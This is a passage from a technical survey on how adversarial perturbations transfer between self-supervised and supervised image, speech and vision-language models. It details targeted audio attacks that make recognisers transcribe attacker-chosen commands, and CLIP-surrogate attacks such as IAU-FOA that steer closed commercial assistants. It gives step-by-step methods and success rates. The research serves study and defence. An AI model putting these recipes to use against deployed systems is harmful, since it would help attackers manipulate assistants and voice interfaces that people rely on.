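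These explanations cover attacks from self-supervised surrogates on supervised victims, the direction all three successful studies tested. The grid from Li and colleagues is still the main evidence on attacks that start from a supervised classifier and aim at a separate self-supervised encoder, and it is negative. Mao and colleagues' result doesn't contradict it, because their contrastive features came from the attacked classifier itself. A model built on a self-supervised encoder might therefore be safer from attacks made on ordinary classifiers than an ordinary classifier is from attacks made on self-supervised encoders, but one grid of CIFAR-10 results is weak evidence for this.

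### Errors of the attacker's choosing

Because these attacks were untargeted, their success rates don't show how often an attacker would get a chosen label.

An adversarial image can fool two models into giving different wrong labels. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda et al. (2023) separated transferred attacks by whether they caused the same mistake in both models or different ones. The same mistake was common, but different mistakes occurred even between similar models, regardless of perturbation size. A larger perturbation therefore doesn't guarantee that the second model will give the same wrong label as the first.

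The targeted results closest to this question are mixed. Lei and colleagues succeeded against SupCon, while Yang and Zhou's attacks on CLIP-type encoders at 4/255 barely raised the target's score on a supervised ResNet-50. SupCon is trained much like SimCLR, and CLIP learns from captions, so neither experiment cleanly tests transfer between a label-free image encoder and an ordinary supervised classifier. A researcher could test this by giving dSVA a target image and counting how often the 12 classifiers return that image's label.

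## Do targeted attacks pass between self-supervised and supervised speech recognisers?

Targeted attacks can pass between speech recognisers that had a self-supervised stage in their training, but they have mostly failed on recognisers trained from scratch on transcribed speech. In these attacks, the attacker adds quiet noise to a recording so that the recogniser transcribes a different sentence, which the attacker has chosen word for word. This is harder than just causing a mistake, which is all that the image attacks that crossed from self-supervised to supervised models had to do.

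Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct text. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. The perturbation budget is usually a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

Here x is the recording and δ is the added noise. At 30 dB the speech has 1,000 times the energy of the noise, and at 20 dB it has 100 times, so a lower figure means louder noise. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) treats noise at 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible and noise at 20 dB as about the loudest that leaves speech easy to understand.

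### The earlier failures

The most thorough early test found no transfer. In *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, a supervised recogniser, changing only the random seed. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and attacked them with the Carlini–Wagner method, which lowers the loss on the target phrase while penalising the size of the noise. The targets were 11 short phrases such as "open the door".

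This produced 17,243 attacked recordings, and none made another copy output the target phrase or even rank it among its ten most likely transcripts. PGD produced another 239,968 recordings, and none of those transferred either. Training copies with the same seed made no difference, because small random variations in how graphics cards compute still led to different networks.

Abdullah and colleagues got some transfer only when the target was almost identical to the original sentence. Their target was the recogniser's second-best guess at the sentence, which for "Mary had a little lamb" might be "Mary belittled a lamb". These attacks transferred 6.5% of the time with quiet noise and 40% with louder noise.

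*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the earlier attacks had fitted DeepSpeech too closely. With a strengthened attack, 5 of 10 commands transferred to other models at a moderate noise level. The researchers looked at each system's top five or ten candidate transcripts, so some of those commands may not have been the first choice. Targeted transfer between recognisers was therefore rare in 2021, but perhaps possible.

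### Attacking two recognisers at once

The self-supervised recognisers in this work all take raw audio, and their encoders first learn from untranscribed speech by predicting hidden parts of it. Wav2Vec2 picks the true hidden piece out of a set of decoys, which is a contrastive task. HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds the piece belongs to, and Data2Vec predicts a network's internal vectors for it. Developers then fine-tune the whole network on transcribed speech with a loss called CTC, which trains it to predict a character for each short slice of audio.

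Olivier and Raj found the first sign that self-supervised models behave differently from supervised ones. They made targeted attacks on a large Wav2Vec2 and tested them on a smaller one that had been pretrained separately. The smaller model's transcripts had a word error rate of 63% against the target sentence, so it got roughly a third of the target's words right. The error rate was 91% when the attacks were made on the smaller model and tested on the larger one, and 86% to 108% for attacks transferred between supervised recognisers.

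Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, then built an attack specifically to transfer. They used 85 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, each three to seven seconds long. The target for each was a real sentence of similar length from another part of the collection. The attack looks for noise that works on two surrogates together:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(f_1(x+\delta),y_t)+L(f_2(x+\delta),y_t)+c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\epsilon$$

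where f₁ is a large Wav2Vec2, f₂ a large HuBERT, L the recogniser's loss and y_t the target sentence. The budget ε gave an average of 30 dB.

The attack ran for 10,000 steps, long enough to start exploiting quirks of the two surrogates. To limit this, Olivier and colleagues checked the noise on a third model, a small Data2Vec, and kept the version with the lowest loss there. They also left on dropout, which switches off a random selection of about a tenth of a network's units at each step, so the noise had to work on many slightly different versions of each surrogate. When they turned dropout off, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred.

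They define the word-level targeted success rate as

$$\max\big(1-\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta),\,y_t),\;0\big)$$

where WER is the word error rate against the target sentence. A rate of 50% means that about half of the target's words came out right, which is different from half of the recordings producing the whole sentence. Abdullah and colleagues had counted only exact matches, so the two studies' success rates aren't on the same scale. The untargeted rate is the word error rate against the true sentence, capped at 100%.

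### Which recognisers produced the chosen sentence?

Targeted success was 88% and 87% on the two surrogates. Olivier and colleagues then tested the same recordings on 12 recognisers not used to make the attack.

| Recogniser | Untranscribed audio in pretraining | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | Libri-Light | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec, large | LibriSpeech | 66.0% | 100% |
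| Wav2Vec2, base | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | LibriSpeech | 53.9% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, large | LibriSpeech | 50.7% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-SAT, base | LibriSpeech | 50.4% | 100% |
| WavLM, base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC | None | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
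| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 5.9% | 86.4% |

Every recogniser in the table learned from transcribed speech at some point, so the use of labels can't explain the gap. The first eight had a self-supervised stage before their labelled training and the last four did not.

For those last four, the targeted rates of 6% to 7.5% may not reflect any control by the attacker. Two English sentences usually share a few words such as "the", which would give a small positive score without an attack. When Olivier and colleagues raised the noise to 22 dB, the four rates fell to between 1% and 4%, as we'd expect if the noise was only destroying accidental matches. The louder noise raised success on most of the self-supervised models, to 96% on the extra-large HuBERT and 36% on the Common Voice model.

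In the untargeted results, by contrast, the four models without pretraining transcribed between 63% and 91% of the words wrongly, at a noise level that most listeners would hardly notice. An attack made on self-supervised recognisers can therefore ruin a supervised recogniser's transcript without making it output the chosen sentence.

The high targeted success rates were also partly due to language models, which favour likely word sequences. Olivier and colleagues used one whenever a recogniser came with it. Because the targets were sensible English, the language model tended to correct the errors left by a partly successful attack. Without it, success on the first six recognisers was 40% to 64% instead of 50% to 81%.

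Most of those six were also closely related to the models used to build the attack. The highest rate came from a larger HuBERT pretrained on the same audio as the HuBERT surrogate, and the second highest from a larger version of the Data2Vec model used to decide when to stop. UniSpeech-SAT, the only one of the six from a different family, had the lowest rate by a small margin.

Olivier and colleagues attribute the lower rates on WavLM and the Common Voice model to their different pretraining audio. This explanation fits the Common Voice model better than WavLM, whose audio included Libri-Light, the collection used to pretrain both surrogates. WavLM also learns to remove noise during pretraining, which might make added noise less effective, but nobody has tested this separately.

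### The same network with and without pretraining

The four resistant recognisers differ from the surrogates in architecture as well as in pretraining. To separate these two factors, Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 networks from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed speech, without self-supervised pretraining. They then ran a simpler, 1,000-step attack on one network at a time and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the others.

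This experiment was scored by characters because a weak attack can change many letters without getting whole words right. Two unrelated sentences differ in about 80% to 85% of their characters, so only a success rate above roughly 20% shows that the attack has partly worked. All the networks below were trained on 960 hours of labelled speech.

| Recogniser attacked | From base, pretrained on 960 hours | From large, pretrained on 960 hours | From large, pretrained on 60,000 hours | From base, no pretraining | From large, no pretraining |
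|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, pretrained on 960 hours | – | 47.1% | 44.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Large, pretrained on 960 hours | 44.6% | – | 37.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Large, pretrained on 60,000 hours | 29.2% | 25.2% | – | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Base, no pretraining | 7.8% | 11.2% | 7.2% | – | 19.1% |
| Large, no pretraining | 8.1% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 22.9% | – |

(The caption in the paper swaps the rows and columns. Its table header and main text agree with the labels used here.)

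Attacks transferred between the pretrained networks, with success rates of 25% to 47%. They failed between pretrained networks and those trained from scratch, in either direction. But they also largely failed between the two networks trained from scratch, where success rates were close to the 20% threshold and no whole words of the target appeared in the output. Although these two networks had the same type of architecture, the same labelled data and no pretraining, attacks transferred between them almost as poorly as between Abdullah and colleagues' copies of DeepSpeech.

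Pretrained recognisers share weaknesses with one another, while each supervised recogniser seems to have weaknesses largely of its own. So although attacks fail to transfer between the paradigms, recognisers don't seem to form two groups in which attacks on one member work on the others. Olivier and colleagues suspect that pretraining leads different models to learn more of the same features.

Differences in accuracy may confound the comparison. The networks trained from scratch had word error rates of 9.1% and 11.3% on clean speech, while comparable pretrained ones had rates of 2% to 3%. Olivier and colleagues had no published recipe to follow, and they acknowledge that Wav2Vec2's creators got 3.0% from a large network without pretraining.

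As a control, the study added pretrained networks expected to be as inaccurate as the base network trained from scratch, because they had been fine-tuned on only 10 hours or 1 hour of transcribed speech. The 10-hour network's error rate was 11.1%, almost the same as the base network's. Attacks from the two large pretrained surrogates still scored about 43% on the 10-hour network, compared with 7% to 11% on the base network, so poor accuracy alone doesn't protect a recogniser.

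The control provides weaker evidence about surrogates. Attacks made on the 10-hour network scored only 13.5% and 5.7% on the two large pretrained networks, and those made on the 1-hour network scored 8.3% and 3.2%. These pretrained but inaccurate networks were also poor surrogates, so inaccuracy may partly explain why the networks trained from scratch failed as surrogates. Olivier and colleagues conclude that both the surrogate and the victim need self-supervised pretraining for attacks to transfer, but their evidence is good only for the victim.

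Pretraining isn't enough by itself either. In word-level scoring of the simpler attack, the base Wav2Vec2 produced no correct target words on six of seven separately pretrained models. A large HuBERT was a much better surrogate, with word-level success of 55% on the extra-large HuBERT and 39% on both the large Data2Vec and the larger-data Wav2Vec2, but it scored zero on the Common Voice model. The rates of 50% to 81% in the main experiment required good surrogates and a long attack as well as pretrained victims.

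### Attacks on the speech encoder alone

All the attacks in those experiments were made using finished recognisers, which had already been trained to transcribe speech. In *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked the encoders directly. They froze wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and trained heads on top for nine tasks, including transcription, keyword spotting, recognising the speaker's intent and identifying the speaker.

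Their attack is untargeted and uses none of the heads. It averages the embeddings from all the encoder's layers and takes repeated gradient steps to push this average away from its original position. For comparison, they added random noise of about the same strength. The table gives three of the nine tasks.

| Encoder in use | Noise made on | Word error rate | Keyword accuracy | Intent accuracy |
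|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 | 19.2% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 5.5% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Nothing (random noise) | 0.5% | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| HuBERT | HuBERT | 26.8% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | 1.9% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| HuBERT | Nothing (random noise) | 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Without noise, the systems made no errors on these three tasks, so the 100 test recordings in each run were probably ones they already handled well. A single attack on an encoder worsened performance on every task built on it, as in the image experiments. Attacks made using the other encoder did more harm than random noise but much less than attacks made using the encoder in use.

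A large shift in the embeddings can leave most of the words intact. In the transcription test, noise made on wav2vec 2.0 shifted its embeddings by an average of 81% of their length and noise made on HuBERT shifted them by 58%, compared with 30% for random noise. People could barely hear the attacks. Five listeners had to match a reference clip to either the clean or the attacked version and were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

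Wu and colleagues did not test any supervised recognisers, but Olivier and Raj did, using a similar attack on the base Wav2Vec2 before it was trained on any labels. At 20 dB, this attack raised the word error rate to 82% and 96% on two recognisers fine-tuned from that encoder. On four supervised recognisers, the rate was 8% to 23%, up from 4% to 6% on clean speech. It was 10% on a large Wav2Vec2, which was about as resistant as the supervised models despite its self-supervised training.

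By contrast, the attack on two recognisers used much quieter noise and still made other self-supervised recognisers write chosen words. It also ran for many more steps and had better surrogates. Another reason for its success may be that the surrogates could already transcribe, so the attack concentrated on changes that affect the text, whereas an attack on an encoder alone can use up its allowed noise on changes that a recogniser ignores. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Olivier and Raj tried to give a recording the embedding of a chosen target, so their experiments don't show how well the targeted attacks used on image encoders would work on speech encoders.

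### Whisper and newer recognisers

Whisper is now the obvious supervised model to test. OpenAI trained it on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, with no self-supervised stage. Its encoder takes a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time, and its decoder produces the text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the ones before it.

Whisper is vulnerable to targeted attacks. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) had full access to nine versions of Whisper and tried to make each transcribe "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Depending on the version, they got exactly that transcription for 53% to 100% of 17 recordings. They had to give extra weight to the first piece of text, which was especially hard to change. So if an attack made on another recogniser fails on Whisper, it probably exploits weaknesses that Whisper doesn't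 share.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, found that an untargeted attack trained on a self-supervised model transferred poorly to a supervised one. The attack works on live speech, so it has to produce its noise before the speaker says the words it will cover. A generator takes the start of a sentence and a language model's prediction of what comes next, then covers the following three seconds with noise at 20 dB. When they trained the generator on Wav2Vec2, which is self-supervised, its strongest setting raised that model's word error rate from 2% to 36%. The same noise raised the rate to 19% for HuBERT, also self-supervised, but only from about 4% to 4.9% for Whisper-small, which is supervised.

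Three variants of the attack, including one made using HuBERT, did no better on Whisper. Xie and colleagues attribute this mainly to Whisper's design. Its decoder can use context to guess a damaged word, its input is a spectrogram rather than the raw audio that the other two models take, and its encoder also receives the clean speech on either side of the noise. Whisper's training differs as well, so we can't tell from this result how much its lack of self-supervised pretraining matters.

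The attack was also limited. Olivier and colleagues made supervised recognisers get most words wrong with a tenth as much noise energy relative to the speech, but they optimised the noise for each complete recording. Xie and colleagues didn't try that kind of attack on Whisper.

Two other recent attacks suggest that better methods can cross between types of recogniser:

- *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) starts from Whisper-small but changes a recording's self-supervised features instead of its waveform, then rebuilds the speech from them. The result also caused errors in CTC recognisers, where most earlier attacks transferred poorly. People who transcribed the attacked speech had a word error rate of only 5.5%.
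- *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks the networks that convert speech into discrete symbols for language models. In one example, Whisper Large turned a sentence about a walk in the park into unrelated text about the Olympics, with a word error rate of 250%. Random noise changed one word of the same sentence.

Both results measure errors against the original sentence, so they show that the attacks damage the transcript but not that an attacker can control it. The first attack is also hard to classify as self-supervised or supervised, because it starts from a supervised recogniser but uses self-supervised features.

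Attacks on a public recogniser transfer much more easily to fine-tuned copies of it, whether or not the original was self-supervised. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Whisper, which is supervised, and two self-supervised models, Wav2Vec2 and MMS, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then made untargeted attacks on the public originals at 27 dB. The average word error rate across all the fine-tuned copies rose from 16% to 93%. In Polish, it rose about as much for the medium-sized Whisper (from 10% to 87%) as for Wav2Vec2 (from 12% to 86%).

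Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish speech instead of 30 lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%. By contrast, full fine-tuning almost completely protected a copy of the image model DINOv2. One likely reason is that the speech models were already recognisers and kept the same task, so fine-tuning may have changed them less. Nafez and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could also choose the fine-tuned copies' transcripts.

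## Do targeted attacks made on CLIP reach models the attacker cannot inspect?

Targeted attacks made on CLIP now often get models the attacker cannot inspect to describe a subject of the attacker's choice. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs using only public encoders. In August 2026 they asked five commercial models to describe the results. Depending on the model, 56% to 81% of the descriptions matched the attacker's target image. The perturbation budget was fairly large, at 16/255, and another language model judged the matches.

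This section covers attacks on vision-language models such as PaliGemma. Pulfer and colleagues ruined PaliGemma's captions with an untargeted attack on its image encoder. Several vision-language models, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder, according to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026). The makers of commercial models mostly don't disclose their encoders, so the attacker needs public models as surrogates.

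### Aiming at a caption or at a picture

On CLIP and similar encoders, an attacker can alter a photograph so that its embedding moves towards that of a caption or another picture, and the match can be closer than natural ones. In *Adversarial Illusions*, Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind, which adds sound and other inputs to CLIP's space. Photographs and their own captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.29. Photographs reached 0.57 with randomly chosen wrong captions after changes of 1/255, and 0.96 after changes of 16/255.

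A very close match to the target on one encoder can be a sign that an attack will transfer poorly. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, gave each ImageNet photograph a random caption as its target. One attack moved the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, and the other moved it towards the embedding of an image generated from the caption. Both attacks used 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255.

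On a CLIP surrogate, photographs aimed at the target caption reached a similarity of 0.57 with it, compared with 0.30 for those aimed at the target picture. Zhao and colleagues then showed the photographs to six vision-language models and used CLIP's text encoders to compare each answer with the caption.

| Model | Unaltered photograph | Aimed at caption | Aimed at picture | Aimed at picture, then queries |
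|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Targeting the generated picture instead of its caption worked better on all six models. On the surrogate, the generated pictures had a similarity of only 0.31 with their captions. An altered photograph that scores 0.57 must get its score from something other than the content of the scene, and other models need not respond to it. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the poor transfer of caption-targeted attacks to overfitting.

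Unrelated answers score about 0.4 on this measure, so transfer alone had almost no effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. BLIP's high score may not reflect transfer, because BLIP was also one of the surrogates. In the last column, the attacker submits many slightly different images to the victim and uses its answers to estimate a gradient. This attack is realistic against a public service, but it no longer tests what the surrogate and the victim have in common.

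### One surrogate or two

In *Adversarial Illusions*, Zhang and colleagues measured transfer more strictly, by whether the victim model chose the exact target label for an ImageNet photograph. They used two open versions of CLIP (a transformer and a ResNet-50), ImageBind and AudioCLIP. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

| Attack made on | ImageBind | CLIP transformer | AudioCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 |
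|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both versions of CLIP | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks made on one surrogate transfer within an architecture but not across architectures. Shared starting weights would explain the results in the table equally well. ImageBind's image encoder started from a CLIP transformer, and AudioCLIP started from a CLIP ResNet-50. The AudioCLIP in the table was only partly trained, so it had probably not changed much from CLIP. The attacks did not transfer to the fully trained version. These results therefore resemble transfer between a model and its fine-tuned version more than transfer between separately trained encoders.

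Attacking both versions of CLIP together closed the gap, but only because the pair included a model closely related to each victim. Amazon's commercial encoder, Titan, was a better test because its design is secret. Only 3% of the attacked images transferred to it directly. Querying Titan an average of about 18,000 times per image, starting from the transferred noise, raised the success rate to 42%, compared with 30% for queries that started without it.

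*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports better transfer than earlier methods across nine CLIP encoders, in both classification and image search. That comparison counts errors of any kind, so it doesn't show whether an attacker can choose the result.

### How the stronger attacks work

Two attacks from 2025 made targeted transfer to commercial models look practical. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, and *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) built FOA-Attack on top of it. Jia and colleagues' attack, IAU-FOA, extends FOA-Attack. It uses five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, the image encoder DINOv2, and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. Leaving out an average over altered copies of the image, the objective is

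$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{5}\omega_m\Big[1-\cos(g_m,g_m^{t})+2\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\big(1-\cos(u_i,v_j)\big)\Big]$$

where g_m and g_m^t are the vectors that encoder m gives to the whole attacked image and the whole target image. The vectors u_i and v_j describe parts of the two images, P_ij is the weight on pairing part i with part j, and ω_m is the weight on the encoder. One round of the attack goes as follows:

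1. The attacker varies the image. FOA-Attack takes a random crop at each step. IAU-FOA makes five copies, multiplies their brightness by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The victim will resize or adjust the image in ways the attacker can't see, so noise that works only at one position or brightness is of little use.
2. They run the copies through all five encoders and compare the whole-image vectors with the target's. A change that affects only one encoder's embedding now contributes less than a change that helps on all five.
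3. They compare the parts. Each encoder produces a vector for every patch, and the attack groups these into ten clusters per image and pairs similar clusters. Noise can push a whole-image vector to the right place without making any region resemble the target. Matching the regions too should leave fewer such shortcuts.
4. They average the gradients over the copies and take a PGD step of 1/255. The attack repeats this 300 times.

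For the pairing in step 3, the attack uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost. Each cluster gets a tenth of the weight. The standard version makes every cluster spend all its weight, so a patch of sky has to match something even if the target photograph was taken indoors. Jia and colleagues loosen this rule for clusters without a good match. They divide each cluster's best similarity by the average over all clusters to get r_i, and set

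$$\phi_i=\frac{0.2\,r_i}{0.2\,r_i+0.1}$$

A value of 1 would require the cluster to use all its weight, and 0 would impose no such requirement. A cluster with average similarity gets 0.67, and one with half the average gets 0.5.

They removed one component at a time and tested each version on six commercial models, using 100 pairs of source and target images:

| Version of the attack | Average success |
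|---|---|
| Complete | 85.5% |
| Equal weights for all encoders | 80.0% |
| Standard optimal transport | 81.2% |
| No matching of parts | 69.2% |
| No changes to brightness or colour | 67.5% |

Matching the parts and varying the image matter most. The refinements to the transport and the encoder weights add four to six points. Random encoder weights reached 81.7%, slightly better than equal ones, so some of the benefit may come from variation itself. No version left out an encoder, so this experiment doesn't show how much the attack gains from using five.

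Running the attack for more than 300 steps didn't help. Average success rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then fell to 82.5% after 400, with a drop on every model. The drop is consistent with overfitting to the surrogates, although success partly recovered to 84.5% after 500 steps.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, for a single gradient step, standard optimal transport beats pairing every part equally with every other. The proof assumes that pairs that match on the surrogate also give a useful direction on the victim. This is close to assuming transfer, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

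### Results on commercial models

The same researchers tested older attacks on 1,000 image pairs. MPCAttack, another attack from 2026, was the strongest competitor on average.

| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| M-Attack | 28.5% | 53.5% | 30.9% | 34.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 58.1% | 34.0% | 39.7% |
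| MPCAttack | 45.3% | 72.4% | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| IAU-FOA | 69.6% | 82.2% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

In the later test, in August, IAU-FOA's success rate was 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It fell on the newer GPT and Claude models but rose on the newer Gemini, so newer models aren't reliably harder to attack.

The AnyAttack result is surprisingly low, given that Zhang and colleagues had reported that its perturbations transferred to four commercial models. *VisInject* (2026) describes the public version of AnyAttack's network as using a single frozen CLIP encoder. Jia and colleagues say they applied their own surrogates and number of steps to nearly all the older attacks, including AnyAttack. It isn't clear how that would work for AnyAttack's network, which is trained in advance, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

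IAU-FOA's average fell from 85.5% on 100 pairs to 75.0% on 1,000. Some of this drop could have come from tuning, because Jia and colleagues chose its settings by testing them on 100 pairs with the same commercial models. But MPCAttack and another competitor, M-Attack-v2, also lost about ten points, which suggests that the smaller set was easier.

The attacks still succeeded more than half the time, on average, against two defences. On the 100 pairs, JPEG compression cut average success from 85.5% to 80.3%, and DISCO, a network that reconstructs a clean version of the image, cut it to 58.7%. The noise is stronger than in many of the earlier experiments. In three example images, the typical change was about 7 brightness levels out of 255, nearly three times that in Pulfer and colleagues' main tests.

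### What counts as success

To score an attack, Jia and colleagues had the victim model describe both the attacked image and the target image in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as success. They told GPT-4o to focus on the main subject and ignore fine detail, and the scale they gave it defined 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details.

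This is looser than requiring an exact ImageNet class. If the target is a beagle, a description of "a dog on a lawn" could pass, while a classifier output of "basset hound" would have counted as a failure. But the judge rarely passes unrelated descriptions. Chain of Attack, an older method, succeeded on 0.1% of pairs, so chance agreement can't explain a rate of 75%.

The reported success rate can depend heavily on the threshold for counting a success. In its original paper, FOA-Attack succeeded 28% to 96% of the time across five closed models, but those figures count any rating above 0.3. On the scale in the 2026 paper, 0.3 to 0.5 means only the same general theme. M-Attack's paper also reports how often descriptions contained the target's keywords. In one set of results on GPT-4o, the judged success rate was 85%, while the keyword rate was 70%, 43% or 14%, depending on how strict the rule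 was.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, sorted the answers into finer categories. They used CLIP to make a single noise pattern meant to get any photograph identified as a hen, and added it to 100 photographs at 16/255. They report success rates of 80% on Claude 3.5, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. These rates include answers that mentioned both the hen and the real subject; answers that mentioned only the hen made up 52%, 34% and 16%. In another 24% of cases, GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural layer over the picture, which Xu and colleagues counted as detecting the attack.

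An attack can also make a model answer wrongly without producing the attacker's target. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that M-Attack fooled UniDiffuser on 73% of images but produced the target on only 23%. Even when such an attack succeeds, it controls the subject of the answer but not its wording. *VisInject* notes that AnyAttack cannot encode a particular phrase. The speech attacks had a stricter goal, because they had to produce the words of a chosen sentence.

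An attack's success also depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind through queries alone, 98% of the images received the target label, but none of the pictures that an image generator made from the same embeddings showed the target. With more queries, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.26 to 0.37, and 38% of the generated pictures showed it. An embedding may be closer to the target label than to any other label but still contain too little of the target for a task that uses the whole embedding, such as image generation.

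### How unfamiliar are the victims?

IAU-FOA reached 91% and 87% on two larger versions of InternVL3, whose smallest version was a surrogate. It also reached 89% on LLaVA 1.6 and 82% on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, so a victim doesn't have to belong to the same family as a surrogate. Using CLIP doesn't make a model vulnerable to every attack on CLIP, since Zhao and colleagues hardly affected LLaVA in 2023. The version of CLIP in LLaVA may have differed from their surrogate.

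Nobody outside the companies can say how much the commercial models share with CLIP. They probably learned from large collections of web images and text, as CLIP did, and those collections likely overlap. Their encoders could also descend from CLIP or a similar model. Zhang and colleagues suggested this as one explanation for their partial success against Titan. Their other explanation was that the attack also works on unrelated encoders. High success on GPT-5.5 or Claude therefore shows that the attack is practical, but doesn't show whether targeted attacks transfer between training methods.

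### Classifiers trained on labels

Xu and colleagues did test ordinary supervised classifiers, and scored them by exact class. Their attack, UnivIntruder, needs the victim's list of class names but none of its training images or answers. For a photograph x with label y and a target class y_t, it computes

$$\cos\big(E_I(x+\delta)-E_I(x),\;E_T(y_t)-E_T(y)\big)$$

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. This compares the direction in which the noise moves the image with the direction from the old label to the target label. Subtracting the clean image's embedding removes some of the peculiarities of the photographs the attacker happens to have. The loss raises this similarity for the target and lowers it for the victim's other classes. The attack also rotates, shifts, rescales and flips the image at random, and covers parts of it, so the noise can't depend on one exact layout.

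They computed the noise on photographs from none of the victim's 1,000 ImageNet classes, with "hen" as the target and a budget of 32/255. The victims were standard ImageNet classifiers from the public library Torchvision. These are the average rates at which seven families of classifier answered "hen", with three other targeted attacks for comparison:

| Attack | Made on a supervised ResNet-50 | Made on CLIP |
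|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 11.2% |
| CGNC | 66.9% | 28.2% |
| UnivIntruder | – | 69.7% |

Clean photographs received this label about 0.2% of the time or less, so the attack clearly caused the misclassifications. Its success rate ranged from 41% on Swin transformers to 85% on MobileNets. The other three attacks did much worse with CLIP as the surrogate than with a ResNet-50 trained on the same images and labels as the victim models. Whether transfer was weak or strong again depended on the choice of attack.

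Without the random changes to the image, the attack's success on the ResNets fell from 78% to 2%. It fell to 20% without the comparison with other classes, and to 67% without the subtraction. A plain attack on CLIP, without these additions, transfers badly to supervised classifiers, which may explain why Yang and Zhou found that moving images towards a caption on ordinary CLIP barely raised the target's score on a supervised ResNet-50.

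Noise of 32/255 is easy to see, and most volunteers in Xu and colleagues' study noticed it. On CIFAR-10, halving the noise limit lowered the attack's success rate from 96% to 71%. Xu and colleagues don't report how halving it affects success on the ImageNet classifiers, or give results for any ImageNet target other than the hen. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers gave the target label to only 15% to 30% of the images.

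CLIP's text encoder also gives the attacker an advantage that an encoder trained on images alone would not. The attacker can use class names as captions to aim at "hen" and away from "partridge" without a labelled photograph. DINOv2 has no text encoder. Jia and colleagues included it among their five surrogates, but they don't report how well an attack made on DINOv2 alone works.

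## Why does transfer to supervised models fail where it fails?

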